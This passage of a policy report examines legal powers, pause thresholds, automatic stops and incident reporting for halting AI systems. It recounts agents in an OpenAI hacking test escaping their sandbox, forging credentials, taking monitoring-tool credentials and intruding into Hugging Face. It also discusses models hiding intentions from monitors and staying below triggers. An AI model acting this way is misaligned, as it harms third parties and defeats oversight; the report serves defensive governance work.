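| Export Control Reform Act (US, 2018) | Technology essential to national security | Require a licence before foreigners get it | Americans can go on using it | Only use by foreign staff and transfers abroad |
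| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | The president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least partly from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Exempts informational materials; the emergency lapses after a year unless renewed | Only through a foreign interest |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | The president finds it necessary for national defence, including critical infrastructure | Put government orders first in the queue, allocate materials and services, demand information | Built to obtain goods, not to ban them; Congress has to renew most of it periodically | Information, yes; a halt, only indirectly |
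| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US, 1986) | Someone intentionally breaks into or damages a computer | Prosecute, or seek a court order | Requires proof of intent | Only if it attacks another computer |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | A general-purpose model breaches the rules or poses a serious systemic risk | Demand documents, test the model, require its restriction or withdrawal, impose fines | Covers models on the EU market; excludes national security | Mostly no |
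| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | An emergency threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Make almost any rule that Parliament could make | Must be urgent, necessary and proportionate; strict time limits | Yes, if it is in the UK |

The economic powers act would suit a case where thieves run a stolen model on rented servers overseas. The president could freeze their payments and forbid American cloud companies to serve them. The act would be a weak basis for acting against an American company whose faulty model is harming American hospitals. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges would be sceptical of an inventive reading of it.

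The Defense Production Act is more useful for finding out what a company is doing than for stopping it. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. To halt a run, the government would have to order so much computing time from the data centre that the run had no machines left. A court might well treat such an order as a pretext. The act does protect companies that obey from lawsuits by customers whose contracts they break as a result, a provision worth copying in any law on AI.

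Computer-crime law seems to fit the July intrusion into Hugging Face more closely, but prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended it, and OpenAI's staff did not know it was happening. Warrants are more promising. In 2021 the FBI got a judge's permission to delete attackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers, in many cases before it could reach the owners. Investigators could perhaps remove copies of an escaped model from hacked machines the same way.

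To preserve evidence, American investigators can order a communications or cloud provider to keep a customer's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. They have to act quickly because providers delete data on a schedule. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable. The preservation power probably does not cover a developer's logs of its own internal tests. For those, prosecutors depend on subpoenas and the law against destroying records to obstruct an investigation.

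The EU has the only law in the table with a power written specifically for withdrawing a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond first, though they may skip this when the matter is urgent. The act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered the July test runs at OpenAI.

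British ministers have the broadest power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, they could requisition a data centre in Britain or order it to shut down. They would have to show that existing law was too slow or too weak. Any rules they made would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used these powers, even during Covid, and they would not apply to servers in Virginia or Oregon.

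If an American model has never left its developer's own data centre, officials could question the company, restrict its foreign staff and prosecute some kinds of harm afterwards, but no federal law in the table clearly lets anyone order the company to stop.

### The case for a new power

Anthropic has asked for government to have the power to stop AI systems, first over releases and then over training. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to prevent or discourage releases that pose a serious danger of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares this proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime and contrasts it with an OpenAI plan under which the evaluator could not block a release.

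In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which opposes a general pause but outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing the most capable models. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a run even without immediate danger if the model was too capable for its safeguards. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process so that it could not act arbitrarily or in secret.

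The strongest argument for extending the power to companies' internal work is that harm can begin there. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a power over releases would not have applied to them. Stopping a training run also does less collateral damage than withdrawing a product. Developers save their progress at intervals, so a pause mostly means idle machines and lost time, whereas hospitals and banks may depend on a model already on sale.

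Another practical argument is that officials will act with or without a proper law. Just Security warned that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except to send more private, one-off letters. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process.

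Some support comes from the companies themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. Their requests differed, though. Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on capability includes no role for government and no enforcement.

### The case against

A government with the power to stop dangerous AI models could also use it against a company that has annoyed it. Something similar had already happened to Anthropic. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the president and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August a federal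 judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's evidence for its actions "slim".

Sacks denied that the June export order had anything to do with that quarrel, and no public evidence proves him wrong. But the same administration issued the order to the same company without stating its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the two were connected. Supporters of a new law can fairly reply that the Pentagon case involved existing powers and that a narrower statute would make abuse easier to detect, though Congress would have to write it narrowly.

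Sacks's own objection is regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October he attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his argument that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. The criticism is fair, because computing gets cheaper while a threshold set in a statute stays the same. A threshold based on tested capabilities, which Amodei now prefers, stays useful longer but gives the testers more discretion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but doubts that the company currently winning the race should design it.

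Seizure also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so, because Congress had not granted it. A president who sent agents into a data centre without a statute would face the same objection. The ruling is a reason not to improvise a seizure, and if anything it favours passing a law in advance.

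Such a law may not come soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

### Safeguards on a stopping power

Much of the argument is now about what conditions to attach to a power to stop AI systems. On 12 June, the day of the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

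Requiring written grounds for an order is the least burdensome safeguard. An official could state on one page which model the order covers, what the model did, which law applies, what evidence exists, and what the company must show to get the order lifted. Details of a jailbreak that attackers could copy would have to stay in a confidential annex. Preparing the page might take an hour, and that delay matters when harm is doubling, so the statute could allow an order by telephone if the written version follows the same day.

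Time limits are harder to get right. The British seven-day rule forces ministers to defend their decision while people still remember the reasons for it. But if a model is beyond its developer's control, a stop should not end because an official missed a deadline. The order could expire by default if the company can show that it controls the system, and otherwise continue until a judge rules.

An emergency order can be reviewed after it takes effect. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago's health inspectors could seize poultry they believed was rotten without holding a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards. The FAA can ground an airline at once by suspending its certificate. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. On that schedule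 Anthropic could have had a ruling by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended. Its rights under the export control act were much weaker, because Congress exempted decisions under that act from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. The body reviewing such an order would also need technical advice from someone other than CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order.

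Compensation is the least settled of the four. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have read this narrowly in emergencies. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that the Army owed nothing for oil depots it had destroyed in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking. An AI developer that lost 18 days of sales would therefore probably get nothing unless Congress provided for it.

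A fair rule would compensate a developer that obeyed a stop order promptly if the reviewer later found the stated grounds to be wrong. It could also cover customers such as Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable and had no part in the dispute. Compensating developers for every stop would reward companies that release careless products, and might make officials hesitate to order one. But if developers were never compensated, they would have a reason to hide a problem or fight an order for hours, as the government accused Anthropic of doing.

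## Decisions that cannot wait for approval

A government may have the legal power to stop an AI system and still act too late. In the earlier example of corrupted hospital records, passing the report upward and getting approval took more than half of the time available. Pre-delegated authority shortens the wait by letting the person on duty take a named action in named circumstances without asking, because a superior has already approved it. When an incident moves too fast even for that person, a machine has to stop the system.

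### Who could act in past emergencies

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel for the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. The employee told the control-room supervisor, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff started closing it at about 5:55 and had shut all 5,500 miles by 6:10, the chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee a month later. Federal rules already required pipeline operators to define what their controllers may do in an emergency, so the authority to stop the pipeline was part of the supervisor's job.

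The pipeline stayed closed for five days, drivers across the Southeast emptied petrol stations, and investigators found no sign that the attackers had moved from the business computers into the pipeline's controls. The order was still defensible, because at 5:55 the supervisor could not tell how far the attackers had got, and a spill, unlike a shutdown, would have been irreversible.

In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, began requiring her own signature on contracts and grants above $100,000, a limit that almost any large disaster deployment exceeds. On 4 July flash floods along the Guadalupe River in Texas killed more than 100 people. CNN reported, citing FEMA officials, that the agency could not position search-and-rescue teams in advance and that Noem did not approve sending them until 7 July, more than 72 hours after the flooding began. The New York Times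 reported that FEMA's call-centre contracts lapsed on 5 July without her approval to renew them, and that the share of calls answered fell from nearly 100% that day to 16% on 7 July.

The department denied that the rule had slowed the response, and Noem called the reports false. A department spokeswoman said Noem had not needed to send FEMA's teams at first because the department was using its other search-and-rescue teams. The department also said its call centre had answered people promptly. Even if the rule did delay FEMA's search teams, the delay may have caused few deaths, because the river rose within about an hour in the dark and most victims probably died before a team from another state could have arrived. The call figures are stronger evidence against the rule. A spending limit could protect public money without risking such delays if it lifted automatically once the president or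 a governor declared a disaster, and auditors checked the spending afterwards.

Knight Capital, a share-trading firm, had given nobody clear instructions to stop trading if its system failed. On 1 August 2012, an employee installing new software on eight servers missed one, and old code on that server began sending orders without tracking how many had been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm had no procedures for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly,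 and those servers then started sending bad orders too.

### Writing the authority down

A useful delegation fits on a card: "The on-call security engineer may stop any internal test, without asking permission, when an agent reaches a machine outside the test. The engineer tells the head of security within 15 minutes. The test stays stopped until the safety director approves a restart." The card gives the power to a role because a named person may be asleep or have left the company. The trigger is something the engineer can observe. The company also has to promise not to punish an engineer who follows the card and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, few people would risk an order as costly as the one at Colonial.

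Such cards cost little to write. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), but did not place them among the ten most important priorities.

### When to pause

The harder part is choosing the trigger. Suppose that a pause costs C whether or not the alarm is true, and prevents a loss L if it is. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, pausing costs C for certain, while carrying on costs p × L on average. Pausing is the cheaper choice when:

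p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

This differs slightly from the earlier threshold of 1 in 51 for declaring an emergency because that calculation included only the cost of false alarms, whereas a pause costs money even when the alarm is true.

The table applies the rule to two invented cases: a test run inside a company, and a public model with millions of users, including hospitals and banks.

| | Internal test run | Public model |
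|---|---|---|
| Cost of a one-day pause (C) | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Loss prevented if the alarm is true (L) | $10 million | $100 million |
| Pause when the probability exceeds | 0.5% | 20% |

An alarm with a 5% chance of being true should stop the test run, because a pause would cost $50,000 and carrying on would cost $500,000 on average. The same alarm should not take down the public model, because a pause there would cost $20 million to avoid an average loss of $5 million.

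Different people should decide whether to stop a test run and whether to shut down the public model. The on-call engineer knows nearly everything needed to judge the consequences of stopping a test run, and can decide alone. That engineer does not know which hospitals have built the public model into their emergency departments, or whether those hospitals can manage without it. A senior executive should make the decision about the public model, with a deputy available at any hour and a contact in each of the sectors that depend most on it.

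A smaller measure can often come first. Suppose that switching off only the public model's ability to run code would cost $1 million and prevent 60% of the loss. The threshold for that step is 1 ÷ 60, or about 1.7%, so the 5% alarm justifies it and the engineer could be authorized to take it. A full shutdown would then cost an extra $19 million to prevent the remaining $40 million of loss, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 47.5%.

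Companies have a reason to set these thresholds too high, because they pay for the pause while outsiders may suffer most of the loss. If nine-tenths of the $10 million loss from the test run would fall on other firms, a developer that counted only its own share would pause at a probability of 5% instead of 0.5%. In July 2026 a large part of the harm from OpenAI's tests fell on Hugging Face. Regulators therefore have grounds to review a company's thresholds, even if they leave each decision to its engineers.

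Nobody can tell a probability of 0.3% from one of 0.6% in the middle of an emergency, so planners should do the arithmetic beforehand. They can use it to choose an event, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test. If that event happens, the engineer stops the run without further calculation. Planners should not assume that such an alarm is almost certainly false. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, an OpenAI employee told Booth (2026) that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while" and that models had broken out of their test environments before.

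### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule removes much of the need to estimate. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of one) it produces. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

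The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, so it continued. Now someone has half an hour to make the case for continuing. The change matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is at the start of an incident, because responders now pause a run when in doubt instead of letting it continue. A responder who cannot reach a colleague or cannot decide also pauses the run.

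The rule still depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders on 27 June knew the activity was real. If OpenAI's staff are allowed to call an alert false because agents in a hacking test are expected to hack, they could make the same decision again. A stricter definition would treat an alert as false only if the agent never crossed the boundary.

A 30-minute check may also be too long. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up the activity, so an agent might work for an hour before anyone stops it. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion on 11 July, it could take about 320 actions in that time. Pausing first and checking afterwards would often be cheaper. In the invented test run, leaving the machines idle for half an hour costs about $1,000. If the agents could do $500,000 of damage in that time, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real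 breach is above 0.2%. Stopping a large training run may cost much more, so a 30-minute check makes more sense there than for a small test.

The monitoring has limits too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives or goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. An agent that did learn to hide them might never trigger the alert that starts the 30 minutes.

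### Too many alarms

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms from bedside equipment needed no clinical action. It had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over three and a half years, and listed staff becoming desensitised to alarms among the causes.

AI monitoring can produce the same problem because it covers so many runs. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day and one run in a million is dangerous, or one every ten days. Its monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second, more expensive monitor rechecks the flagged runs and removes 95% of the false alerts, but also 10% of the real ones. A responder needs 30 minutes for each alert.

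| | First monitor only | With the second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | About 100 | About 5 |
| Chance that an alert is real | About 0.1% | About 1.8% |
| Responder time a day | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Dangerous runs missed | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 9 |

With the first monitor alone, the chance that an alert is real is below the 0.5% threshold for the test run, so pausing on every alert would waste money, and a small team could not check them all. Adding the second monitor makes it worthwhile to pause on every alert, but the two together miss more of the dangerous runs. OpenAI's staged system makes a similar tradeoff. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

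Real figures are scarce, but IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Among tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, or roughly seven a day, which a team can handle. No real conversation reached the highest level. But OpenAI released those figures in March 2026, before the intrusion, and they do not cover the hacking tests from which it came, so the low count did not guarantee that the company was seeing every problem.

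Under the 30-minute rule, a tired responder can no longer let a run continue by doing nothing, but may clear alerts too readily, since researchers whose work stops several times a week will press for quick clearances. The company can guard against this by having someone else recheck a random sample of the alerts that responders marked as false, and by staging breaches to see whether anyone clears them. Many of OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts came from its own staff deliberately testing the system.

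### Stops that need no human decision

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades. In the United States, if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading halts for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before trading ends. No official has to judge whether the fall is justified, and everybody knows the rule beforehand. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

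Exchanges chose these figures after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased trading volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

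During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered because they required a fall of 10%. A narrower breaker on the Chicago futures exchange halted trading in E-Mini S&P 500 futures for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares had no such pause, and some traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators lowered the market-wide thresholds and added pauses for individual shares.

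A badly chosen threshold can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt at 5% and a full closure at 7%. On the fourth trading day, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the scheme that night. Many observers blamed the narrow gap between the thresholds, because investors who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second.

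OpenAI now has its own automatic stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitors may alert staff or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk. To pause a job, they send its identifier to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. At their pace on 11 July, the agents could have taken about three actions in 35 seconds.

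Control Room also refuses every request if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where an outage mainly delays work, but a public service that worked the same way could cut off hospitals because of an ordinary software fault. OpenAI uses a narrower stop for its public models. Its *Misalignment monitoring* explains to software developers that the system ends one conversation and offers no general way to resume it. Stopping one conversation does so little harm that the threshold can be low, even for a model with millions of users.

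A narrow stop may come too late, because monitoring runs alongside the conversation and an agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor detects it. Stopping the conversation does not reverse what the agent has done. If the agent has moved half of a company's database, for example, somebody may have to repair the damage by hand. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop sending further actions, preserve the records and have a person check what the agent has already changed.

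### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher argues that an automatic stop suits some losses of control better than others. In an accidental case, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, and separating them ends the harm. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly for these cases. In an adversarial case, an AI system is working against the people trying to contain it. Gruetzemacher recommends responding with increasingly severe measures. People at progressively higher levels authorise each measure and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

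The distinction explains why a five-second pause was enough in 2010. The traders were not trying to defeat the exchange, and the pause gave buyers time to return. The distinction also shows what was wrong with restarting OpenAI's tests on 7 July, as if the problem were an accident that a reset would clear. Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat restores the original danger.

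But the July agents are hard to place in either category. They forged credentials, shared information and got past barriers, which looks adversarial, yet they were trying to score well on a test and showed little sign of wanting to escape human control. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap. The agents' motives matter less to a responder than whether they will look for another route when one closes, which the logs may show within minutes.

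The Knight Capital failure also fits the theory poorly. The fault was plainly an accident, but a 15-minute halt that reset itself would have let the same code resume the same bad trades. Gruetzemacher partly addresses this by advising that systems return in a diagnostic "safe mode" after a breaker trips, until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

Tying automatic action to accidents and human authorisation to adversaries creates a more serious problem. An adversarial system may be easiest to stop just after it escapes, before it has copied itself elsewhere, a short period that Gruetzemacher identifies as urgent. A ladder that needs a more senior signature at each step adds the most delay when there is the least time. An AI developer can avoid this by letting a machine stop a system and requiring a person to release it. A nuclear reactor, one of Gruetzemacher's examples of a breaker,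 shuts down automatically when a measurement passes its limit, but staff have to review what happened before it restarts.

An adversary could also exploit automatic stops by learning the trigger and staying just below it, or by tripping the breaker on purpose to shut down a service. Varying the monitoring and keeping some triggers secret would make evasion harder, and keeping each stop as narrow as possible would limit the damage from sabotage. Gruetzemacher generally rules out circuit breakers for the gravest measures, such as cutting power across a country, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. The stopping rule leads to the same conclusion, since C is then so large that only near-certainty could justify the order.

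### What developers have put in writing

Outsiders can judge some of this from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%.

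Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. An on-call engineer could not act on such wording. A company that combined the best governance practices from each of the 12 companies would score 75%, so most of what is missing already exists at a competitor.

The scores measure published commitments, and a company may have better procedures than it publishes. They also predate the changes that followed the July intrusion. They are still a fair measure of what a government could rely on, because officials cannot base emergency plans on a procedure that nobody outside the company has seen.

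### Permission to restart

A stop is easier to order if people know how to undo it. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of almost $1 million against Colonial, alleging that poor planning for a manual restart had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown. A company that rehearses its restart reduces C, so it can justify stopping on weaker evidence. If practice cut the cost of pausing the invented public model from $20 million to $5 million, the threshold for stopping would fall from 20% to 5%.

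The person who approves a restart should not belong to the team that wants to resume. That team bears the cost of every idle day and has usually convinced itself that it has found the fault. Waiting is often the better choice, because after one escape, another is no longer a remote possibility. In the invented test run, a 20% chance that the agents escape again means an expected loss of $2 million, the same as the cost of leaving the machines idle for 40 days.

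After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs, to decide on exceptions to safety requirements. An AI company could give a chief risk officer the same independence, but few have said they have one. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. If a public model has harmed people outside the company, the approver should come from outside too, as when CAISI examined Anthropic's new safeguards before Fable returned.

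Whoever approves a restart needs evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. For a restart, the document should explain what the agents did, what has changed since and how the team tested the change. OpenAI had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, which lets a company learn something before it takes the full risk again.

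The approver also needs a deadline for answering requests to resume a run. If requests sit unanswered for a week, researchers will pressure the on-call engineer not to stop the next run. A company could require a first answer within a day, with written reasons, and keep the run stopped until the approver is satisfied.

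## Getting information to the people who need it

An on-call engineer can stop a company's own system without asking anyone, but a hospital or a rival developer can protect itself only if somebody tells it what is happening. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for four days without knowing what the other had. The table lists what responders need from one another, with suggested times for an incident in which harm doubles every few hours.

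| Information | Who usually has it first | Who needs it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | On-call staff at the developer or the victim | A government duty officer and whoever may be hit next | Within an hour | "Agents from one of our tests are on the internet. We don't know where." |
| Technical indicators | Engineers reading the logs | Security teams at other organisations | Within hours | Server addresses, file names, stolen credentials |
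| Common operating picture | Nobody, because each organisation has a part | Everyone in the response | Updates at fixed times | One list of who is affected, what is switched off and what is still unknown |
| Evidence | Owners of the affected machines | Investigators and reviewers | Saved at once, studied later | Logs, model versions, a record of who decided what |

An incomplete warning within the hour helps the next victim more than a full account a week later, but companies tend to hold back the first warning until they finish investigating.

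### WannaCry and the missing picture

On Friday 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017, revised 2018).

WannaCry locked devices at only 34 of those trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, for example because they had shut down their own email and other systems. They had received no central advice in time to help them decide, and staff went back to pen and paper. Some of these trusts may have escaped infection by disconnecting, but more than half of the affected trusts suffered disruption caused at least partly by not knowing what was going on.

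During the WannaCry attack, some organisations called the local police, and others called NHS England, which oversees the health service, or NHS Digital, which ran its shared computer systems. The health department had a plan that assigned roles but had never tested it locally, so it was not clear who should lead. The attack began in the morning, and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. It took over as the single point of coordination at 6:45 p.m., when the attack was nearly over. That same evening a security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more devices by activating a "kill switch", a web address that the software checked before it did any damage.

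Many NHS trusts could not use email because WannaCry had infected their systems or because they had shut those systems down. One national body telephoned chief executives. Front-line staff used WhatsApp on their own phones, and both trusts and national bodies told the auditors that it worked well. It helped that WhatsApp ran on equipment outside the network under attack and that the people using it already had each other's numbers. It would not have helped staff reach someone whose number they did not have, and messages on private phones are hard to collect for a later review.

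In an AI emergency, responders have another reason to keep a separate communication channel, because an agent inside a company's network may be able to read the company's email. OpenAI's agents took credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Responders should therefore have a printed copy of the response plan that includes telephone numbers.

NHS England's information about the attack stayed incomplete. It first counted 37 infected trusts, three of them wrongly. It identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was more than 19,000. It never learned how many ambulances hospitals had turned away, because nobody collected the figures during the attack. Assigning one person to record such figures could have preserved them.

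The kill switch was also a useful indicator. By mid-September, health officials had found 92 more organisations whose machines had tried to contact its address, although some of the contacts may have come from security staff checking it. Responders can use indicators to find victims who have not reported anything, as long as somebody checks the matches.

NHS Digital had also sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch that would have protected them, but the department had no formal way to find out who had done so. After the attack, NHS Digital built a portal through which trusts confirm that they have acted on an alert. AI warnings need the same kind of confirmation, because a warning can't help anyone if it sits unread over a weekend.

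### SolarWinds and information that could not travel

The SolarWinds intrusion unfolded much more slowly. The intruders had been in federal networks for months before anyone detected them in December 2020. On 13 December CISA ordered agencies to disconnect affected software, and three days later the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies formed a coordination group. The group met daily at first, then a few times a week. CISA also made agencies file status reports on a common template so that it could compare them.

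An intelligence official told GAO that sharing information was difficult and time-consuming because law enforcement, companies and intelligence agencies worked at different classification levels. A CISA official reported trouble passing on data from law enforcement. Both wanted a shared channel other than email, and the intelligence official thought the process should have been automatic instead of manual.

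A shared channel would save time, but it would not settle whether the people on it may see classified information. Intelligence agencies already address this problem with a "tearline", a short unclassified passage at the foot of a classified report that the reader can detach and pass on. It omits how the agency got the information and includes what the recipient should do. A hospital can disconnect a flawed AI system without knowing which intercepted message revealed the flaw. Analysts have to write the tearline at the same time as the report, since clearing a classified document for release afterwards can take days.

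Missing evidence also slowed the response. The intruders had arrived months earlier, but some agencies kept logs for only 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Six of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA could not produce enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. AI developers could have the same problem, because they may discover a slow theft of model weights long after the provider has deleted the records.

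GAO's findings rest mainly on what officials remembered, and only 12 of the 24 major agencies had completed reviews when it asked. GAO did not measure how many hours of delay classification caused. Its interviews are better evidence of where information was delayed than of how much harm resulted.

The response to the Exchange attacks a few months later went better in one respect. About ten companies joined the coordination group as formal partners. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) credits their involvement with speeding up a one-click Microsoft tool that helped victims patch and clean their servers. The White House was praising its own idea, but GAO also found that bringing in companies had helped. Microsoft could fix the problem, which the government could not do itself. The developer would be in the same position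 in an AI emergency, so it needs to be in the group from the first meeting.

### Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. The last column of the table shows when a report on the July 2026 intrusion would have been due under each law if the law had covered it and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found its link to Hugging Face.

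| Law | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Shorter deadline | Due date for July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened | 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 23 July |
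| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 25 July |

The California deadlines come from the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, and the New York ones from IRMI, an insurance publisher. The EU act only requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay". The EU's numerical deadlines come from a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply.

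All three dates fall after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and more than a week after the agents' last recovered action at Hugging Face. In practice, none of the laws would have helped, because New York's act had not taken effect and the California and EU laws probably did not cover the hack.

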